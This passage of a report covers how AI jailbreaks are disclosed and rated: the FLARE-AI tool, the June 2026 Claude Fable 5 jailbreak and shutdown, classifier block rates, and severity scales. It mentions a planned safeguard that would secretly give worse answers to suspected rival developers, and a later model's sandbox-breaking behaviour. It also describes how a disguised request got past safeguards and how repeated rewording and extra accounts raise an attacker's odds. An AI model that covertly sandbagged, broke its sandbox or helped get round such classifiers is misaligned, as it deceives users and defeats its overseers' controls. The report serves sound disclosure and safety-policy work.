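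FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models involved. The user chooses who should get the file, or downloads it and sends it themselves. By default the tool keeps no copy. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

Reports to CERT/CC go through VINCE, the system Kuszmar had used for "Time Bandit". Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC specialists review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it's warranted. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project from the university's Software Engineering Institute, said that a person who spots a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors' models share it. CERT/CC's staff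 can look across products. She also said they could give AI flaws CVE numbers, the standard identifiers that let different companies refer to the same vulnerability. CERT/CC didn't assign one to either of the April jailbreaks, and the fields for a standard severity score are empty in its record of the notice.

It's too early to say whether FLARE-AI gets jailbreaks fixed. At its release, Zhu and colleagues described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and invited people to send a first test report. Security researchers had already used prototypes to write up real flaws they had found, but those sessions tested the form, not vendors' responses. Longpre and colleagues left FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates and handling speed to future research. There appear to be no published figures on how many reports people have sent since, and no CERT/CC notice is known to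 have started with a FLARE-AI report.

There is also no evidence yet on how often vendors answer. The developers of FLARE-AI consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the companies behind four of the eight services in the April notice. The list of organisations consulted doesn't include Microsoft, DeepSeek, Mistral or X, which are behind the other four. Giving advice on a form also doesn't commit a company to answering the reports the form produces. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want a dedicated clearinghouse for jailbreaks, call FLARE-AI a concrete first step but note that it depends on AI companies choosing to engage.

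If the tool had been fully working in March 2025, it might have reached X on the same day as the others instead of 33 days later. It would have been less likely to change what happened next, because five vendors had 50 days' notice from an established coordinator and four of them still had no statement in their entries when CERT/CC published.

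## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: two reports, a shutdown and an announced fix

On 1 July 2026, the day FLARE-AI's developers announced their tool, Anthropic restored public access to Claude Fable 5. In the three days between the model's release and its withdrawal, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had publicly reported a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had made a separate jailbreak report privately, which led to the US government order that took the model offline. Neither report appears to have gone through a coordination centre.

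| Date (2026, US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| By 10 June | Pliny the Liberator publicly claims to have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| By 11 June | Amazon's researchers find a way past the safeguards and notify Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells US officials |
| 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at or close to the company |
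| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| 13 June | White House adviser David Sacks gives the administration's account |
| 14–16 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington without reaching agreement |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a retrained classifier |
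| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Sources other than Anthropic also support the main dates. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) covered the launch the day it happened. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the policy change in a post on X. The 1 pm call is the least certain entry, because it comes from anonymous sources on one side of the dispute.

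### Fable 5's safeguards at launch

Anthropic considers the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The safeguards allowed the company to offer that model to the public. A jailbreak was therefore potentially more serious than the same jailbreak of a weaker model.

Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch. In its 12 June statement, the company said that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Its launch post had warned users to expect false alarms.

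Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives an example. The day after launch, its author asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the service switched to an older model to answer. The article also describes a safeguard that would secretly give worse answers to anyone who seemed to be using Fable 5 to develop a rival AI model. Anthropic had mentioned this on page 13 of a technical document, and researchers objected so strongly that by the evening of 10 June it had promised a visible switch to Opus 4.8 instead. Outsiders can test a visible switch much more easily than a hidden safeguard, because a deliberately poor answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

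### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for posting jailbreaks of new models soon after their release, claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 within a day of its launch. Because the claim was public, Anthropic probably learned of it at about the same time as everyone else. SecurityWeek reported that the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

Anthropic's later statements differ slightly. On 12 June, it said that the potential jailbreaks people had disclosed to it had produced either "entirely benign responses" or minor findings that gave no help specific to a Mythos-class model. On 30 June, it said that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far fitted its new "minor" category. Neither statement names Pliny. If the second covers Pliny's claim, Anthropic was by then treating it as a jailbreak, though a minor one. It may have reassessed the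 claim, or just started using the word "jailbreak" more broadly.

There is no sign that Anthropic changed anything in response to Pliny's claim, or that the claim influenced the government. When Anthropic announced the retrained classifier, it mentioned only Amazon's technique. The company understood that officials had received one potential jailbreak, and Sacks described the finder as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, a description that fits Amazon.

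### How Amazon's report reached the White House

The Wall Street Journal identified Amazon researchers as the people who found the jailbreak, according to the Washington Examiner's 13 June article, *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). The fullest reconstruction is Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), for which they interviewed more than half a dozen people on various sides for Fortune. They report that Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards and that the company then promptly notified Anthropic.

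On Thursday 11 June, Jassy mentioned his team's findings to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks could threaten banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

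The details of these calls come from two people familiar with Amazon, so they may show the company in a favourable light. Amazon's part sounds more deliberate in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), whose sources say the company called officials on Thursday night to share a report about a national security threat. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, but Axios doesn't name them or describe what they had found.

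It isn't clear whether Amazon was testing Fable 5 on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon didn't settle the question, saying only that governments often ask its advice about security risks and that it doesn't share the details of those discussions.

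Whichever version is right, Anthropic had very little time to act on the report before the government heard about it, because Fable 5 had been out for two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent. Telling officials privately is different from publishing, but the government demanded action the next day, whereas CERT/CC usually gives vendors 45 days before it publishes a vulnerability.

### What the two sides say happened on 12 June

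Sacks co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and used to be the administration's AI czar, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. He wrote on X on 13 June that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that "Dario refused" (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). He added that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and was surprised that Anthropic didn't want to cooperate with a reasonable safety request (reproduced in Reece, 2026).

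An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source on Anthropic's side said the government called at 1 pm, cited an unspecified "national security threat" and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After learning that the controls were coming, Amodei and other executives spoke to officials and argued that the jailbreak was relatively simple and would work with other models.

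Both sides agree that officials already wanted the models withdrawn before sending the directive, and that Anthropic left them online. They disagree about how much warning Anthropic had, but even by its own account, more than four hours passed between the first call and the letter.

The two accounts also describe the request differently. Sacks said Anthropic could have fixed the jailbreak instead of withdrawing the model, while the company's source mentioned only withdrawal. Anthropic probably could not have retrained and checked a classifier in 90 minutes. It released one 18 days later, though some of that time must have gone on negotiation and outside testing. Anthropic might have managed a cruder temporary block that day, but neither account mentions one. If no such block was possible, "refused to fix" meant in practice that Anthropic refused to take the model offline while it worked on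 a fix.

The directive is better documented because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Herrera and Nolan report that it required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and that it threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive also covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

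The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the shutdown. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. Sacks denied that an earlier dispute over military use of Claude had played any part. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

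### Whether the jailbreak was dangerous

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities by making a request it would normally refuse look like routine programming work. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic mentioned this code on 30 June but not in its 12 June statement, which described only the discovery of a few known, minor vulnerabilities.

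Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities. Eight models could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not given access to any ability unique to a Mythos-class model.

Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security and a former Microsoft security specialist, to assess Amazon's report. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers using it. In an interview with The Atlantic that Willison (2026) excerpts, she said Anthropic wasn't paying her and described the result as "the model working as intended". Her review is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own account, although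 Anthropic chose her as the reviewer.

She also explained, in the passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Amazon's researchers had tested the model on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. They needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs. These scripts may be what Anthropic called a demonstration of an exploit, since testing a repair often involves trying to trigger the original flaw.

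If the flaws used in the report are easy enough for Haiku 4.5 to find, the test can't show whether the technique would also have unlocked what Fable 5 does better than other models. To find that out, researchers would have to try the technique on difficult code in which Mythos 5 finds serious flaws and Opus 4.8 doesn't. If the jailbroken Fable 5 found them too, the government's concern would have been justified. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe a test like this, and the administration hasn't published one.

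This is probably why the comparison with weaker models didn't persuade officials. One told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats, because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. On that view, the strength of the model behind the safeguard is what matters, whereas Anthropic was arguing about what had got past the safeguard. Both questions are reasonable, but the second is much easier to answer from the evidence Amazon collected.

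The argument for withdrawing the model at once was that a simple change of wording that worked on easy code might also work on hard code, and nobody had ruled that out. The argument against was that every known safeguard has some narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic warned that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new model releases. Withdrawal also took tools away from people who repair software, and Moussouris and others signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls.

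The order could also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its report contributed to the loss of Anthropic's two most powerful models for nearly three weeks. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. There's no evidence yet that either has happened.

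The table sets out how well other sources support the main claims about Amazon's report and the government's response.

| Claim | Main source | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak | Anthropic | The Wall Street Journal, Axios and Fortune had already reported it |
| Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government | Herrera and Nolan | Weak: Anthropic had a copy of a report by 12 June, but that doesn't settle the order |
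| Officials asked for withdrawal before issuing the directive | Sacks | A source on Anthropic's side agrees, but describes less warning |
| The directive covered all foreign nationals | Anthropic | Bloomberg obtained the letter |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic | Moussouris found the results unremarkable, but nobody appears to have published a rerun |
| A Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak | Unnamed sources cited by Semafor | None; Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it |

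### The retrained classifier

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor but still fixed it, by training a new version of the safety classifier that checks cybersecurity requests. It hasn't described the work in detail, but it explained its usual procedure when it revised Fable 5's biology classifier in August. Staff first rewrite the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules about what to block and allow, and ask experts to comment. They then produce new training examples from the rules, retrain the classifier on them and check that it still catches harmful requests.

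The June fix was meant to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. That behaviour was close to ordinary debugging, which probably explains the extra false alarms. Anthropic didn't say how many there were.

Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that CAISI called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". In its announcement, Anthropic itself used the phrase to describe both the old and the new safeguards, and said that CAISI's researchers agreed. CAISI evidently thought well of the version that Amazon had got past, so its praise can't show that the fix made a difference. Success rates for Amazon's technique before and after the change would have been more informative.

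### What "over 99%" means

Anthropic's figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report. A different jailbreak might work much more often or not at all. Anthropic also didn't say how many attempts it made, on what code, or whether it reworded the requests. The 2023 tests of GPT-3.5 showed that rewording can matter a lot.

A safeguard with a 99% block rate can still fail against an attacker who tries many times. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that 100 attempts in a row fail is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. With 69 attempts, the chance is about even.

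"Over 99%" could also mean 99.9%, in which case the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 10%. Anthropic also says that in the few cases where the model does respond, its answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Someone who needed three successes would have about an 8% chance of getting them in 100 attempts if each had a 1% chance of working.

Real attempts, however, aren't independent. A classifier tends to classify the same text the same way, so sending an identical request 100 times may be little better than sending it once. In the extreme case, 1% of possible requests always pass and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one at random and keeps repeating it then has a 1% chance of success, however many times they try. Similarly, if the technique works on only a few pieces of software, most attackers will fail on the software they want to target.

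Attackers can also learn something about what the classifier recognises from each blocked attempt and change their wording, so their hundredth attempt may have a much better chance than their first. The 63% figure is too high for someone who repeats one request, but it could be too low for someone skilled at finding new ones.

Monitoring changes the result again, because an attacker has to succeed before the vendor bans the account. If each attempt has probability *p* of passing, and each blocked attempt has probability *q* of leading to a ban, the chance of ever succeeding on one account is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). With *p* at 1% and *q* at 5%, that comes to about 17%. (The 5% is invented, since Anthropic hasn't published such a figure.)

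| Situation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 independent attempts, 1% pass | 63% |
| 100 independent attempts, 0.1% pass | 10% |
| One request repeated 100 times, and 1% of requests always pass | 1% |
| Up to 100 independent attempts, 1% pass, 5% chance of a ban after each block | 17% |
| The same with five separate accounts | 60% |

The last row shows why bans work best when new accounts are hard to get. Monitoring would still help if they were easy to get, because without any bans, 500 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success. But Anthropic can't ban everyone whose requests the classifier blocks. Many of them are programmers fixing their own code, and the June change added more of these false alarms, which makes a block weaker evidence of misuse.

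### How open the fix was

Anthropic was much more open about this fix than OpenAI was about its handling of the ChatGPT jailbreaks in 2023. It named Amazon, gave a success rate and listed the models it had used for comparison, including its own. Users also got a notice whenever the classifier blocked a request, so programmers could tell a new safeguard from a model that had got worse.

Some of this openness was unavoidable, because the withdrawal had affected every user, newspapers had already identified Amazon, and officials had accused Anthropic of refusing to act. Anthropic could hardly have brought the model back without explaining what had changed. It might have said less about the fix if the report had drawn less attention, and no announcement of a fix followed Pliny's claim.

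Anthropic didn't publish Amazon's report, the tests behind the 99% figure or the increase in false alarms. Its announcement gave CAISI's findings only a single phrase. The government hasn't published its technical reasoning either. Outsiders therefore had the conclusions of three organisations that had studied the jailbreak, but little of the evidence.

They could still check some of it. Moussouris had described the technique publicly in mid-June, so from 1 July anyone with an account could try it on Fable 5 and count how often it was blocked. They could also test weaker models on code with publicly known flaws, but not on the code Amazon had written for its test. Publishing the description was less risky than usual because Fable 5 was offline at the time.

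They couldn't measure the improvement unless they had tested the technique during the three days when the old classifier was public. Amazon had done so and could have repeated its test in July. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon, but neither company has announced a retest by the original finders.

Anthropic also changed how it would handle future reports. It opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks of this kind and began drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, so officials may hear about the next one from Anthropic itself, but the promise doesn't cover telling the public. Anthropic also promised to share the new safeguards with the government so that officials could test them independently.

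### Later changes to the safeguards

Two months after the relaunch, Anthropic reversed part of the policy that Amazon's technique had got around. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which accompanied a new version of the model on 1 September, said that users could now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still blocked requests to write exploits for them, carry out penetration testing or search for flaws in compiled programs, where the original source code isn't available. The new policy therefore allowed only one of the two things that Amazon's researchers had obtained in June.

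This fits Anthropic's argument that finding flaws was always a borderline case. It also makes the June fix harder to study. Someone who tries Amazon's technique on a recent version and gets a list of vulnerabilities hasn't shown that the fix failed, because the model would have given them the list anyway. They would have to test whether the model also writes the exploit.

Users had been pressing for looser safeguards. Moussouris titled her follow-up post *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of an AI company whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. With Fable 5.1, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5. The reduction came partly from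 more accurate classifiers and partly from the new permission to look for flaws, but Anthropic didn't say how much each contributed.

The most recent change appears to be in Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% in early testing. If the two reductions are comparable, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16 requests for every 100 that Fable 5 blocked after its return. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the first reduction in Claude Code and the second across several products.

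Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in Fable 5.1. It commissioned tests of Fable 5.1 from two outside organisations, as well as automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which doesn't rule out less severe ones. Anthropic hasn't published a new figure for Amazon's technique on either version, so the 99% figure applies only to the classifier of 1 July.

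Anthropic also changed its monitoring in September, when it loosened its 30-day retention rule. It announced a system that would keep records in the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer's staff would normally do any human review. Until that system is ready, eligible business customers can use the model with no retention. If someone reports a new jailbreak in the meantime, Anthropic won't be able to search those customers' past conversations for it.

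## How severe a jailbreak is: the rating schemes of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic called the jailbreak in Amazon's report minor, while US officials treated it as a national security threat. They had no agreed scale for rating its severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a similar mismatch across the industry. Researchers have found universal jailbreaks in some of the most advanced models, including one that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, but the jailbreak that led to a shutdown was allegedly narrow.

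Vendors also need ratings to decide which reports to deal with first, because they will never run out of jailbreaks to fix. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. A rating could also affect when a government hears about a jailbreak. Anthropic has promised to tell US officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, which requires deciding which ones are significant.

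Anthropic published a draft rating scheme in July 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released its own in November. Both resemble the scale that security teams use for software.

### The scale for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether they need an account first, and how much data they could read or change. A formula then calculates the score from the answers. Scores below 4 are low, scores from 7 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9 or above are critical. Vendors, security teams and regulators have used CVSS as a common reference for nearly two decades, according to Resilient Cyber.

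The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) doesn't fit jailbreaks well, because most of its questions concern damage to the system that has the flaw. A jailbroken chatbot usually keeps working normally, and the harm falls on whoever the attacker targets with its answers. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* describes how one bug bounty company deals with this. The company keeps CVSS for ordinary security flaws but works with each customer to draw up a separate severity table for AI safety findings, based on the type of harm, the people affected and the customer's worst case.

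### Anthropic's draft, step by step

Anthropic wrote its draft with partners in Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations early access to its strongest model for defensive work. It calls the scale Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. As Anthropic sets it out, a reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes:

1. Capability gain is how far one successful jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score is 4, for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if the model produces many wrong answers and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones.
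2. Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. A jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, as does one so easy to find that it might as well be public. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

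The first axis concerns skill at hacking, while the third concerns skill at handling language models. A jailbreak that takes a very experienced prompter to use might still produce exploits that impress experts.

If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops there and rates the finding CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the reviewer adds the four scores, and the total determines the level, from CJS-1 (low) to CJS-4 (critical). *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of SQL injection like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

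Risk is usually calculated by multiplying how bad something is by how likely it is. Adding these scores has a similar effect, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If every extra point tripled the risk, to use an invented factor, two more points for capability gain and one more for discoverability would make a jailbreak 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, times as serious. A score of zero for capability gain needs its own rule, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk however easy it is to use, and a plain sum would still give it points for being easy.

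The level from the sum is a floor. Reviewers can raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The vendor has no way to fix it soon.
- It becomes much worse in combination with another unfixed jailbreak.

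The discoverability axis could encourage finders to publish jailbreaks. A jailbreak posted on X scores higher than one reported privately and otherwise kept quiet, so if vendors work through reports in order of severity, a finder who wants a quick fix has some reason to publish. CERT/CC noticed the same incentive with software flaws long ago, which is partly why it set a deadline. A vendor could counter it by scoring private reports as if they were already public when it decides what to fix first.

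Security practitioner Chema Alonso welcomed the draft because he expects the new scale to make a technique's real impact easier to understand. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on his Spanish-language security blog El lado del mal, notes that many research papers judge a jailbreak only by testing it on standard sets of blocked prompts. The 2023 studies of ChatGPT had this limitation, since a vendor can't tell from a 95% success rate whether the answers would help anyone do harm.

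### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a logging component that much Java software uses. It became public in December 2021 and got the maximum CVSS score of 10. Anthropic uses it to show that capability gain depends on the date of the assessment.

Two of its three entries describe a hypothetical jailbreak in December 2021 that gets a model to find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw at the time, so the jailbreak greatly increases what attackers can do and gets a higher severity rating. In the third entry, somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same result. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so this jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0.

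Log4Shell's CVSS base score, by contrast, is still 10, because the flaw does as much damage to an unpatched server as it ever did. A company that hasn't updated its software should use that score. Anthropic's scale is for deciding what to do about the model, and blocking the model from finding Log4Shell today would protect almost nobody.

The 2021 case also shows why reviewers may need discretion. A jailbreak that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, which would lower its total even though the flaw affected a huge number of systems. Reviewers would have good reason to raise the level.

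### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework has the same four parts under slightly different names. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that each part is scored from 0 to 3 and falls under either severity (how serious the jailbreak is) or likelihood (how easily someone could find and use it). The final rating combines the two and runs from low to critical. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum wants to help organisations identify the most serious jailbreaks and prioritise fixes.

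| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | The Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain: top score of 4 for expert-level output | Capability gain: top score of 3 for matching a model without safeguards |
| Range of uses | Breadth: 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | Capability scope: 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
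| Effort to use it | Ease of weaponisation: higher if the model does more of the work | Ease of deployment: 0 if an expert must steer it, 3 if a novice can run an automated attack |
| Effort to find it | Discoverability: 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Ease of discovery: 0 if it takes heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure, 3 if anyone can look it up |
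| If the gain is zero | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Usual policies and ordinary security ratings apply |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
| Status | Early draft, open to comments | Open to comments until 21 December 2026 |

Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum and may have helped write the second, but the article has no confirmation of this.

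The most important difference is in the top score for capability gain. Anthropic compares the jailbroken model with a human expert, while the Forum compares it with the same model without its safeguards. For a very capable model, the two tests should give the same result. But a weak model with its safeguards completely removed might pass the Forum's test and still be no more useful than a free scanner. The Forum also scores a jailbreak as zero if existing models or tools can do as much, and that rule presumably takes priority in such a case.

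In the Forum's version, capability gain also limits the overall rating, serving as what Tom's Hardware calls "a floor and a ceiling." This probably means that a jailbreak offering very little can't be rated critical just because it's public and easy to use, and that one offering a lot can't be rated low just because few people know about it. Anthropic's draft has no such ceiling when capability gain is above zero. Conversely, neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari mentions the Forum's framework having a rule that lets reviewers raise a rating but never lower it.

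The Forum plans to test version 1.0 on a range of jailbreaks and advises people not to rely on it yet. It also warns that a rating of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless. A vendor might still ban the user responsible, for example, or fix an ordinary security flaw that the jailbreak exposed.

### Scoring Amazon's report and an imagined universal jailbreak

The June report is a good test of both schemes because the two sides disagreed strongly about it. The table gives scores on the Forum's four components, with a rough equivalent on Anthropic's scale. These scores are the author's own, and another reviewer could reasonably choose different ones.

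For comparison, the table includes a hypothetical universal jailbreak of a model as capable as Mythos 5. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), which announces a public ranking of models' safeguards, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. The hypothetical jailbreak meets that threshold in cybersecurity. It works for finding flaws and writing malware, a beginner can use it, and the model's answers are as good as they would be without safeguards.

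| | Amazon's report, judged on the code it used | The same technique, if it also unlocked the model's full ability on hard code | Universal jailbreak, found at great expense and kept private | The same universal jailbreak, posted online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | – | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | – | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | – | 3 | 0 | 3 |
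| Total out of 12 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Rough level on Anthropic's scale | CJS-0 | CJS-3 | CJS-3 | CJS-4 |

The first column is based on Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do everything in the report. Under both schemes, scoring ends there with a zero. In the second column, scope gets a 1 because finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are related tasks, and deployment gets a 1 because Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps. Discovery gets a 3 because the technique was simple and Katie Moussouris described it publicly in mid-June.

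The rating is therefore either zero or high, depending on whether the technique works on difficult code, and nobody has published a test of that. A shared scale probably wouldn't have ended the dispute in June, because Anthropic would have put a 0 in the first row, officials would have put a 3, and both could have followed the remaining rules correctly. But both sides would have seen that they disagreed about one measurable quantity, and they could have run the test while the model was offline.

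The same Anthropic document also classifies cybersecurity requests as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders want the ability. Finding a vulnerability is low-risk if other models can find it too, but developing an exploit is high-risk whether or not other models can do it. Amazon's researchers got an exploit in one case, so part of their result was a type of request Fable 5 should have blocked, even though its severity was close to nothing. A vendor can reasonably decide to fix a CJS-0 jailbreak, as Anthropic did in June.

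Calling a jailbreak "universal" doesn't determine its rating either. If a jailbreak unlocked every kind of attack a model could help with, but the model could do no more than free software, the attacker would gain nothing and the assessment would end there under both schemes.

### Vendors grading themselves

Resilient Cyber argues that a framework owned by the companies whose models it rates will have the same credibility problem as a software vendor scoring its own flaws. In the June case, Anthropic carried out the comparison that produced the low rating, and it had an incentive to reach that result because a low rating supported its argument for bringing Fable 5 back.

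Anthropic's rule against lowering a level offers some protection, since a reviewer who reaches a high total can't then argue for a lower level. But the rule applies only after someone has chosen the four scores. A vendor that wanted a low rating could give capability gain a zero and never have to score the other axes.

Publishing the criteria helps more, because outsiders can score the same jailbreak and compare results. They can check three of the four components fairly easily by seeing whether a technique is public, trying it on different tasks and measuring how much help it needs. Capability gain is harder to check, because a reviewer has to know what the model can do without safeguards to give the Forum's top score, and normally only the vendor and a few trusted testers have access to that version. Government bodies such as CAISI and AISI are probably best placed to check this score,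 if vendors give them the unrestricted model.

Outside groups can also measure safeguards themselves and ignore the vendors' ratings. FAR.AI ran 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200. This is useful evidence from a group that built none of the models, though FAR.AI does test models for some vendors. But the test measures how hard a jailbreak is to find, not how much an attacker gains from it, so it doesn't measure severity. It also covered only a basic set of attacks, and a model can pass and still have a universal jailbreak, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave's example on GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

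Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent organisation to maintain the scale. Its first choice is OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8. That system covers much more than jailbreaks, including poisoned training data and misbehaving agents. Resilient Cyber's author is one of the project's founding members and acknowledges the bias. The other founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, JP Morgan and MIT, but also from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Vendors would therefore have less control over the scale under OWASP, but they would still be involved.

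There are also practical reasons to let vendors grade first. They get the report first, they can test the technique on the unrestricted model that day, and some software vendors already score flaws in their own products. A vendor's score seems acceptable as a first estimate if a government tester or the finder can challenge it. As far as is known, neither scheme gives the finder a formal right to challenge a score.

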